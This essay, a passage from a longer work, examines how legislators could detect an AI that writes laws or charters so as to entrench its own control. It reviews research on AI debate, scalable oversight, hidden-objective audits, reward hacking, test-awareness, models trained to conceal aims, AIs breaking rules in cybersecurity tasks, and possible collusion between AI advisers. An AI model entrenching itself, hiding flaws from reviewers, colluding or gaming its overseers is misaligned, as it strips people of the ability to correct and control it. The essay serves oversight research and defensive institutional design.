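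Tax law has a similar tool. In the 1920s Evelyn Gregory wanted to pay less tax on the sale of shares that her company owned. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it a few days later, which passed the shares to her. This met the literal definition of a corporate reorganization, which the law taxed lightly. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose and the transaction was not what the law was meant to cover. Many countries have since passed general anti-avoidance rules, which let authorities cancel the tax benefits of a transaction designed mainly to obtain them.

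Legislators could put a comparable rule in an AI-written constitution. It might let a court strike down any provision that in practice gives the AI more control than a stated limit, however innocent the wording. This would remove much of the designer's advantage in prediction, because the court could look at the provision's actual effects instead of forecasting them.

The rule would have to refer to effects, because a designer could easily satisfy a rule about purpose alone. Gregory hadn't written the tax code, so the court could compare her scheme with what Congress wanted. An AI that drafts a law can also draft its statement of purpose. If the AI writes that the law should promote "continuity and expertise in public forecasting," a judge who consults the statement will find that the clauses favoring old suppliers serve that purpose. Legislators should therefore write the purposes themselves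 before they ask for a draft. They would also need judges who don't depend on the AI for advice about the law's effects.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This seems useful when the law's designer forecasts better than its reviewers, because by the renewal date they can judge the law by its results instead of the designer's predictions. The clause also means that supporters need a majority to keep the law, whereas critics would otherwise need one to repeal it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

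The broader record of sunset laws is less encouraging. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states copied it within five years. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that around a third of them had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work. Occupational licenses are a useful test of these reviews, since many states review them regularly and economists have long argued that some mainly protect existing workers from competition. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight times in 40 years that a state had removed a license requirement. License holders have a strong reason to attend the hearings, while each customer loses too little to bother.

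Legislatures can also renew temporary laws out of habit. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was supposed to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years, until it passed a permanent law. Temporary laws may deserve renewal, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews failed.

The history of American telephone surveillance is better evidence. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the government demand business records for terrorism investigations, and it had an expiry date. From 2006 a secret court allowed the NSA to use the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress extended the section several times without public debate about this program, which was secret until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk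 collection. The expiry date gave opponents a vote they might not otherwise have had, but it did little good until the public knew how the government was using the law.

A mandatory review therefore needs measurements that the designer doesn't control. Before adoption, legislators could decide what to count, such as the share of agencies that use the AI's forecasts or the number of officials who could do the work without it. An independent office would collect the figures from the start. The review also shouldn't come too early, because legislators may see a law's benefits before its drawbacks, like players who vote on a slowly rising fee after only ten rounds.

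Repeated reviews help only if legislators keep the ability to act on them. Suppose each review has a 30% chance of removing an entrenching law, independently of the others. Ten reviews would then remove it about 97% of the time. But suppose the law also weakens its opponents, so that the chance halves after each review, from 30% to 15%, then 7.5% and so on. Then even an unlimited number of reviews would have only about a 49% chance of removing it, and the first review would account for most of that. The best time to remove a bad law is therefore in its first few years, when there is the least evidence about it.

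### When the designer writes the way out

All of these remedies depend on procedures that are themselves part of the institution. If the AI drafts those too, it can weaken them without removing any. The constitution could have a sunset clause that renews the law automatically unless two thirds of legislators object, which puts the burden back on the critics. It could require an expert review but let a board advised by the AI appoint the experts. The safeguards would still look generous on paper. Such barriers can be effective, as in Chile, where opponents of the electoral law needed 26 years to replace it.

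The AI could also leave the procedure alone, so a simple majority could still end the arrangement, but make expiry so disruptive that hardly any legislators would vote for it. For example, if the government closed its own forecasting office in the second year, legislators in the tenth year would have to choose between renewing the law and running the country without forecasts.

Legislators can reduce this danger by writing the exit rules before they see the AI's draft. A short set of rules could make the law expire after a fixed time, let a simple majority end it sooner, and bar any other clause from changing either rule. Software could check that a draft follows these rules, as it could for the tennis club's committee. Legislators would also have to pay for a working alternative, perhaps a small human forecasting office or a second supplier, and practice switching to it every year. That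 spending would look wasteful while the AI performed well, so a later government would be tempted to cut it.

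## Reviewing rules with the help of other AIs

Legislators could also ask a second supplier of forecasts about the first supplier's proposals. Reviewers who could never have written the rules might still be able to check them with help from AI critics, if finding a flaw is easier than writing a flawless design. It may be easier because a critic needs to find only one bad clause that a reviewer can recognize as bad.

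That reasoning works best for a designer that makes honest mistakes. A designer that wants to entrench itself may need only one flaw to survive the review, and it chooses where to put that flaw. The critic then has to find it, and reviewers have to understand why it matters.

### How a debate would work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to organize this help. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human then decides which AI said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal was mainly a training method, in which AIs would learn from many debates to give answers that survive criticism. Legislators could also hold a debate about a single draft.

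Suppose a draft constitution makes an AI the state's official budget forecaster. Article 12 lets parliament dismiss it by a simple majority once an audit board has certified that a replacement is ready. Two other AIs debate before a judge whether parliament could always remove the forecaster within a year. The first says yes, citing the simple majority. The second objects that the board could delay its certificate. The first replies that Article 31 gives the board 90 days. The second points out that the board needs five of its seven members to act, and that Article 40 requires a cost forecast from the forecaster before anyone can fill a vacancy. With three seats vacant, the forecaster could therefore block its own dismissal by withholding the forecast. If the first debater has no answer to this, the judge only has to read two articles and confirm that four members are too few for the board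 to act.

The debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose one side claims that a budget with a million entries gives the AI's suppliers less than 2% of spending, and the other says the total is wrong. The first side states a total for each half of the budget, the second says which half is wrong, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one entry, which the judge can look up.

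Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate would let a judge with modest computing power settle a huge class of problems that the judge could never solve alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. With real people and AIs, the method depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which only experiments can test.

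"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a weak judge that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in a debate. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the lying program didn't have to name its false digit in advance. Legislators could apply this by requiring the designer to state the purpose of each clause before the critics begin.

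### What happens when the judge can see everything

Much of the early evidence came from reading tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AI debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. However, some of the benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden text, and the benefit shrank in tests where judges could read the text themselves. A proposed constitution is public, so experiments in which the judge has all the material are a better guide.

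*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger AI's solutions to programming and logic problems. The stronger AI proposed a solution, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker AI judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solutions without a critic. Adding the critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones.

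In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense. A legislature could test candidate critics on drafts with known flaws and require its staff to verify each objection. The legislature may not need a long debate, since a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

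In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants who instead questioned a single AI, which argued for one assigned answer, were no more accurate afterward. Debate helped some AI judges and seemed to hurt others.

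These gains are small compared with what a constitution would require. If reviewers were right 57.6% of the time about both honest and entrenching rules, a pass would multiply the odds of a restrained designer by about 1.4 (0.576/0.424). The best method for groups, a weighted vote, reached 65.3%, which gives a multiplier of 1.9. In the earlier example, where entrenching rules did twenty times as much harm as a real restraint did good, the multiplier had to exceed 20. Professional reviewers with months to work should do much better than volunteers who read one short debate, but nobody has measured how much better.

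The way AI advisers interact also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements together, and weaker AI judges did better with this than with debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Cooperation is riskier than debate, though, if the advisers might share an interest in getting the rules adopted. Debate is also vulnerable, since such advisers could stage a disagreement about something minor.

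### Style, explanations and training

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that would stick, and kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI judges. The rewritten speeches moved people's verdicts 8.6 points toward that side (uncertainty range about 3 to 14), whether it was right or wrong. An AI that designs an institution could likewise test its arguments on other AIs before presenting them to human reviewers.

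Even an ordinary explanation can mislead AI reviewers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers less often when a plausible explanation came with them, by about 13 percentage points on average. Explanations written to persuade had no larger effect than plain ones. Legislators could therefore show their AI critics only the rules at first, and share the designer's reasons after the critics have given a verdict.

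Developers could also use debate earlier, while training the designer. An AI that learns from its reviewers' approval can drift toward rules that merely look good to them, as in the example of the modest and expansive drafts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a similar process by training an AI on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the AI soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell.

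With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for an AI trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. This matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach AIs to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

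### As the designer pulls ahead

All these results depend on how far the designer is ahead of its reviewers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this effect by having AIs of different abilities play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. They rated general ability on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for each one it loses.

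Engels and colleagues fitted trend lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

| Game | What the stronger AI tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the one killer in a group | 13.5% |
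| Debate | Win a judge over to a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly, more skilled judges did better in most of the debates, while more skilled debaters had no clear advantage. Adding steps also makes failure more likely, because every step must work. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time.

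Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to hiding an advantage in a law. The attacker had to change a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input, and the overseer then inspected the code. In the games played, even the strongest attackers won barely half the time against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate comes from extrapolating the trends, in which attackers improved faster than overseers as they became more capable. But stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. The programs were short and the models are now old, so it is unclear whether this would hold for a much more capable AI writing a long law.

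### Wrong arguments with no visible mistake

Debate can also fail for reasons other than a wide gap. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions under increasingly careful rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer. Both sides knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

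Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a very large number known not to be prime. A quick test can prove that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value *X*, and none above it either. One of these claims must be false, but working out which would be a large step towards factoring the number, which may take far too long. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the opponent could explain why factoring is hard. In their physics debates, the bad arguments looked much more like good ones.

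The same thing could happen with a constitution. Suppose the designer claims that all 40 agencies will remain able to replace the AI for the next 20 years, and supports this with 800 claims, one for each agency in each year. A critic has studied many similar arrangements and is confident that at least one agency will become dependent on the AI, but can't predict which one or when. If one claim is false and the judge checks 20 at random, there is a 2.5% chance of finding it. An honest designer might need to make the same 800 claims, and a critic could say just as confidently that one of them must be wrong. As with the bank's loan pools, the judge could recognize the flaw if someone found it, but has no good way to search for it.

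*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and challenges its probability as too high or too low. It breaks that claim down further, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a human to answer. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, with more points for larger errors.

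Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can find an estimate that is far off only by luck, so it gains little from having hidden the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can protect itself in this way against any prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

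An honest prover can also win, but only under two main assumptions. It must know the answer to every smaller claim that could come up, and its argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its claims to be true and each has a 1% chance of being false, the total doubt can reach 20%. If the conclusion fails only if at least ten are false, the doubt can't exceed 2%. The method rejects unstable arguments even when the prover is honest, because it can't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

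The method also needs much more computing power when an argument has many layers. If small doubts can grow fourfold in each layer, each added layer cuts the guaranteed reward for honesty to a quarter, and the estimator needs roughly sixteen times as much computing power to keep its errors below that reward. Three of the coauthors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof. The result is a theorem about ideal players and assumes that the human's final answer is correct.

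Legislators could ask for safeguards that back each other up, partly because the argument for them is more stable and so easier to check. Suppose parliament can remove the AI through a vote, an expiry date, a court order or the budget. The argument that parliament can remove it is fragile if all four methods have to work, but very stable if any one is enough. The four should depend on different people, or a single failure might disable them all.

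### Breaking down the next twenty years

Debate suits claims about the text of a constitution. To decide whether parliament can fill a vacancy without the AI's help, for example, the judge only has to read a few sentences. Claims about who will hold power in twenty years are harder to settle by debate because they depend on smaller forecasts that the judge can't look up, such as whether the finance ministry will still employ its own forecasters in year six. Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin toss is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and nobody will know whether these forecasts were right until long after the vote.

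Chance makes it harder to check a long simulation one step at a time, because the original method works only if each step has a single correct result. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a later version that allows for chance, in which the judge settles a dispute by sampling the disputed step many times. Reviewers could do that with a computer model of the economy, but they can't rerun a year in a real country, so the reliability of the verdict would depend on the accuracy of the model.

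The AI's real reasons may also be impossible to write down in a usable form. It might have learned from thousands of historical cases that a certain kind of board loses its independence, much as an experienced doctor recognizes an illness at a glance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's reasoning can be short while the version a human could check is too long for the AI to produce. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

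Critics can still help by describing a specific way for the AI to gain power. Reviewers can check whether the rules permit each step, and can often remove the danger by changing one clause, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is. The likelihood is harder to judge. A story with 12 steps that each have an 80% chance has only a 7% chance of coming true as told, so a designer can fairly dismiss almost any single story as improbable. But there could be hundreds of other routes to the same result, and a critic might have to describe many of them before reviewers saw that the result was likely.

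Legislators could also ask for shorter forecasts. If the law expires after three years, a debate about those three years is more useful than one about the next twenty, and reviewers will soon learn which AI was right. Over several renewals, they would build a record of each AI's accuracy. That record would be less informative about an AI that expected its advantage to appear in year 15, since it would have good reason to forecast the early years honestly.

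### How good are the advisers?

Choosing between constitutions means judging plans before anyone has seen their results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking AI models to choose the better of two research proposals on AI safety. Experienced researchers created the answer key by scoring the proposals, discussing their disagreements in pairs and then revising their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were clearly apart and whose scorers were confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

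With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The answer key records what experts preferred, not which projects would have succeeded, and the experts themselves agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Still, the same generation of AI could do much of a skilled programmer's work. Legislators shouldn't assume that a model that excels at checkable tasks will judge institutions well.

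*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also roughly three times as effective at raising real donations. It would be dangerous for reviewers to rely solely on an AI adviser with these skills and mediocre judgment, because its confidence and fluency would be poor evidence that it was right.

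An equally persuasive opponent should cancel some of that advantage, which may be why people in Carro and colleagues' study learned from debates but not from a single adviser. The opponent must also be independent. Many of the experiments used two copies of one model as the debaters, which is convenient for research but would be a poor choice for a parliament, since the copies may share the same blind spots and interests. Holland and colleagues add that even a debater who argues honestly for the right answer can influence what the judge believes about other questions by choosing which true things to mention.

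### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether reviewers could find an advantage that a designer had hidden in a set of rules. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that did, though older or unpublished ones may exist. Backdoor Code hid flaws in programs. SocioHack planted loopholes in regulations but didn't test whether reviewers could find them.

A direct test would need pairs of charters for invented institutions, such as a regional water authority. In each pair, one charter would limit the AI that runs the authority, and the other would slowly entrench it. The same AI should write both so that people can't tell them apart by style. The researchers would also need to simulate the region to establish who gains under each charter, preferably with several models of how people behave. In the entrenching version, the AI's advantage should appear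 only after 10 or 15 simulated years, so that the test measures how well people forecast rather than how carefully they read.

No current AI is known to be far better than people at predicting the effects of constitutions, but researchers can create that gap artificially. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the stronger side information that the judge lacks. Here the designer could run the simulation as often as it liked, while reviewers received only a general description of the region. The researchers could then vary how many runs reviewers get of their own and measure how quickly detection falls as the gap widens.

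To compare review methods, researchers would randomly assign reviewers to five groups: those working alone, with the designer's explanation, with one critic, with a full debate, or with a critic and some simulation runs. Each group should see as many honest charters as entrenching ones, so that it couldn't succeed by rejecting everything. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches more than 95% of entrenching charters, a group would have to review about 60 different ones and catch them all. If each of the five groups reviewed 60 charters of each kind, there would be 600 reviews. At one review per person per day, these would take one person less than three years, or a team of 30 about a month.

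The designer should also get several attempts. After each round, it would learn which charters the reviewers had rejected and write new ones, as a real designer could after a failed bill. A method that caught 95% of the first batch and 40% of the fifth would protect a legislature only until the designer learned how the review worked.

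## Examining the designer instead of the rules

A designer that learns how reviewers test its work can write charters that pass, but it still has reasons for choosing each clause. Reviewers could try to find out those reasons, which would spare them much of the forecasting. For example, they wouldn't need to predict who will control a water authority in 2046 if they could show that the AI chose the rules because it expected to be in control itself.

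Chile's planning documents revealed an aim of this kind, but researchers had to wait decades for someone to hand them over. An AI's developer has much better access, since it can save every draft, run the AI on the same task hundreds of times, and record the AI's internal activity as it writes.

### Evidence about a drafting task

Suppose an AI drafts the charter of a regional water authority that will depend on an AI forecasting system. The drafting AI gives the forecasting contract an eight-year term and explains that planning a reservoir takes that long.

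The saved drafts might include a version with a three-year term. That would show that the AI considered a less entrenching option, but not why it dropped it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reason might appear there. This written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read, but a model can leave out things that influenced its answer.

Developers could also test the AI by changing who benefits. They would give it the same brief many times, sometimes adding that it will hold the contract and sometimes that a rival system will. If it proposed an eight-year contract for itself and a three-year one for the rival, its argument about the reservoirs would look like an excuse. This test would miss an AI that favored AI systems in general, or one that guessed the test's purpose.

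The last source is internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can partly interpret these numbers, and might find that the AI was considering its own future position while it wrote the clause. But an honest drafter also has to consider its future position to prevent entrenchment. Investigators would therefore need to show that the thought affected the clause, for example by suppressing that activity and seeing whether the term dropped to three years.

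In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it began the line. They then altered the model's internal activity to replace the rabbit with a mouse. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house." An AI's motives in drafting a charter are probably spread over many more steps than its plan for a rhyme, so the same experiment would be much harder.

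### Four teams and a planted aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether people can find a model's hidden aim. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to work out what was wrong with it.

The altered Claude aimed to do whatever reward models score highly, even where their scoring is mistaken. Reward models are programs that score an AI's answers during training in place of a human judge.

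According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, the researchers planted the aim in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on the other five, so it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits.

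Each team had three days. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the aim.

The successful teams searched the training data for text about the model's odd habits. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break internal activity into recurring patterns that people can label. They had the model write the user's side of a conversation too, because it had learned to hide its aim mainly when answering as the assistant. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the interpretability tools worked by helping investigators trace the strange behavior back to the training data. The invented documents in that data described the planted aim almost outright, and a real developer might have no such documents to find.

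A legislature would normally be in the fourth team's position, because the developer holds the weights and the data. Outside assessors have begun to get better access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations on 16 November 2026. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone would notice if the models did so. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

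### How often automated auditors succeed

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer, so researchers have built AI auditors that can play it repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI investigator audited the model from the four-team game. It found the model's aim 13% of the time under standard settings, and 42% of the time when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations. It succeeded only when it had a sparse autoencoder built from text that included the invented documents.

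Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove that dependence by translating internal activity directly into words. One copy of the model turns the activity at a single point into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Since both begin as copies of the same model, they might have learned to pass information in a private code. But when the researchers reworded the descriptions and translated them into French, the rebuilding got only slightly worse, so the second copy was relying mostly on the plain meaning of the words.

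*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tested auditors on many more planted behaviors. The researchers made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. Two of the behaviors could matter a great deal in an AI that drafts laws: skepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

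Auditors can more easily catch a model that hasn't learned to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI auditor examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and two harmless ones.

| Test | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-team game | People with weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams succeeded |
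| Four-team game | People with chat only | 0 of 1 |
| Same model, Bricken and colleagues | One AI investigation | 13% |
| Same model, Bricken and colleagues | Pooled AI investigations | 42% |
| Same model, no training data, Anthropic | AI with translated activity | 12–15% |
| Same model, no training data, Anthropic | AI with other tools | under 3% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI with chat only | 35.5% |
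| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI with the best tool | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | AI, average across tools | 22.2% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Person with AI | 3 of 3 saboteurs caught, 0 of 2 harmless models flagged |

Better tools can help a lot. In one version of the model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. But those tools barely helped on the hardest models. Some misled the auditor, because a technique meant to make models more honest produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

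Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the results don't show how often the auditor would accuse an innocent one. If it never did, a clean audit with the best tool would multiply the odds that a designer is innocent by 1/(1 − 0.58), or about 2.4. At the 22.2% rate, the multiplier would be about 1.3. Both are far below the multiplier of 20 that reviewers needed in the earlier example.

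Researchers planted all of these aims in models far weaker than the designer imagined here. Brief training on one subject can leave a clear trace, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses that trace by comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. If a designer acquired its aim gradually throughout training, there might be no clean original to compare it with. The designer might also understand the auditing tools better than the auditors did.

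### Less to read and more suspicion of tests

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it was moving away from trying to understand neural networks completely and toward safety work that would produce results sooner. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into words as useful, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Their descriptions can be wrong, as in the rabbit example, where one mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the text, but an invented reason for an eight-year contract would be much harder to catch.

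Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out how. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A designer with that ability could weigh two contract terms and leave no written comparison, even if it wasn't trying to hide its reasoning.

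AISI had warned of this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. It concluded that existing methods largely work on today's systems but their foundations are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about how much developers can learn from situations staged to tempt a model into misbehaving.

One reason for doubt is that models often suspect they are being tested, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports. They don't always say so. Anthropic's translations suggested such suspicions on 26% of the problems in a popular programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. These figures are better for comparing situations than for measuring exactly how often a model is suspicious.

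A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about the test itself, yet heeded warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

OpenAI could check its tests against a large amount of ordinary work. Developers can't do this for constitutions, because hardly anyone asks an AI to write a real one. They could hide the contract test among routine jobs, such as drafting parking by-laws, but an AI waiting for a chance to shape a constitution would have little reason to bias the parking rules.

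### Asking several AIs to draft the same rules

Comparing drafts from several AIs can help reviewers tell gradual drift from a plan, and it can also expose a single odd clause. Suppose four companies' systems draft the water authority's charter from the same brief. Three of the drafts set terms of two to four years and one sets eight. Reviewers then know which clause to question without forecasting anything. Asking the other three systems to assess a finished draft would take less work but reveal less, because they would start from the designer's text and might miss what it left out.

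The comparison is useful only to the extent that the AIs are independent. Their training data includes much of the same law and economics, and some may have learned from each other's output. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained half of their models on another AI's output. They had a version of Claude act out each hidden behavior in 3,000 conversations, then trained Llama on the transcripts, and Llama acquired the behavior. If four systems had acquired a bias toward long contracts from a common source, they would all propose eight years, and their agreement would look like expert consensus.

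AIs from different companies can also share a failing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study broke the rules of some cybersecurity tasks, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI found no clear link between rule-breaking and capability, and thought training methods played a large part. A legislature that asked any two of these models whether a shortcut was acceptable might get the same wrong answer from both.

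Reviewers can measure how often AIs make the same errors by planting tilted clauses in sample drafts. If each of four AIs misses 20% of the planted clauses, and they err independently, all four should miss only about one clause in 600. If all four miss one in ten, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

This measurement wouldn't reveal collusion, because the AIs could report every planted clause they recognized and stay silent about the real one. They might not need to exchange messages, since each could see that it might one day benefit from a clause favoring whoever holds the contract. Legislators could make collusion harder by hiding who wrote each draft and including human drafters, who couldn't expect to hold the contract.

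### Making the designer disclose what it rejected

Legislators could require the AI to submit the options it rejected, with its reasons for rejecting them. If it chose an eight-year term of office over a three-year one, for example, a reviewer could ask what the extra five years are for. But the AI could list only poor alternatives, or give whatever reasons it expected reviewers to accept. It might also have rejected the best alternative without writing it down.

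The developer could provide a better record by running the AI designer 200 times on the same brief. Reviewers could then compare the submitted draft with the rest, much as analysts compare an electoral district map with computer-drawn ones. If only four of the 200 drafts gave the AI at least as much control as the submitted one, a draft picked at random would favor the AI that much about 2% of the time. The AI would then have to explain why it submitted that draft.

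These reruns can reveal that the AI picked a favorable draft, but not a tilt that all 200 drafts share. Shared training could produce such a tilt. An error in the AI's forecasts could too, and the AI's explanations would then be honest but wrong. A designer that knew about the reruns could also tilt every draft on purpose. Drafts from other companies' AIs might expose the tilt, unless those AIs had the same tilt or were colluding. Collusion could also corrupt the record if another AI chose which drafts to keep, so the developer should automatically store every draft where no AI can edit it.

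### A sincere designer with a slightly wrong aim

If a designer conceals its aims, auditors can look for differences between its stated reasons and its real ones. The model in the four-team game knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, and auditors won by discovering that it knew. A designer that sincerely pursued a slightly wrong aim would have no such knowledge for auditors to discover.

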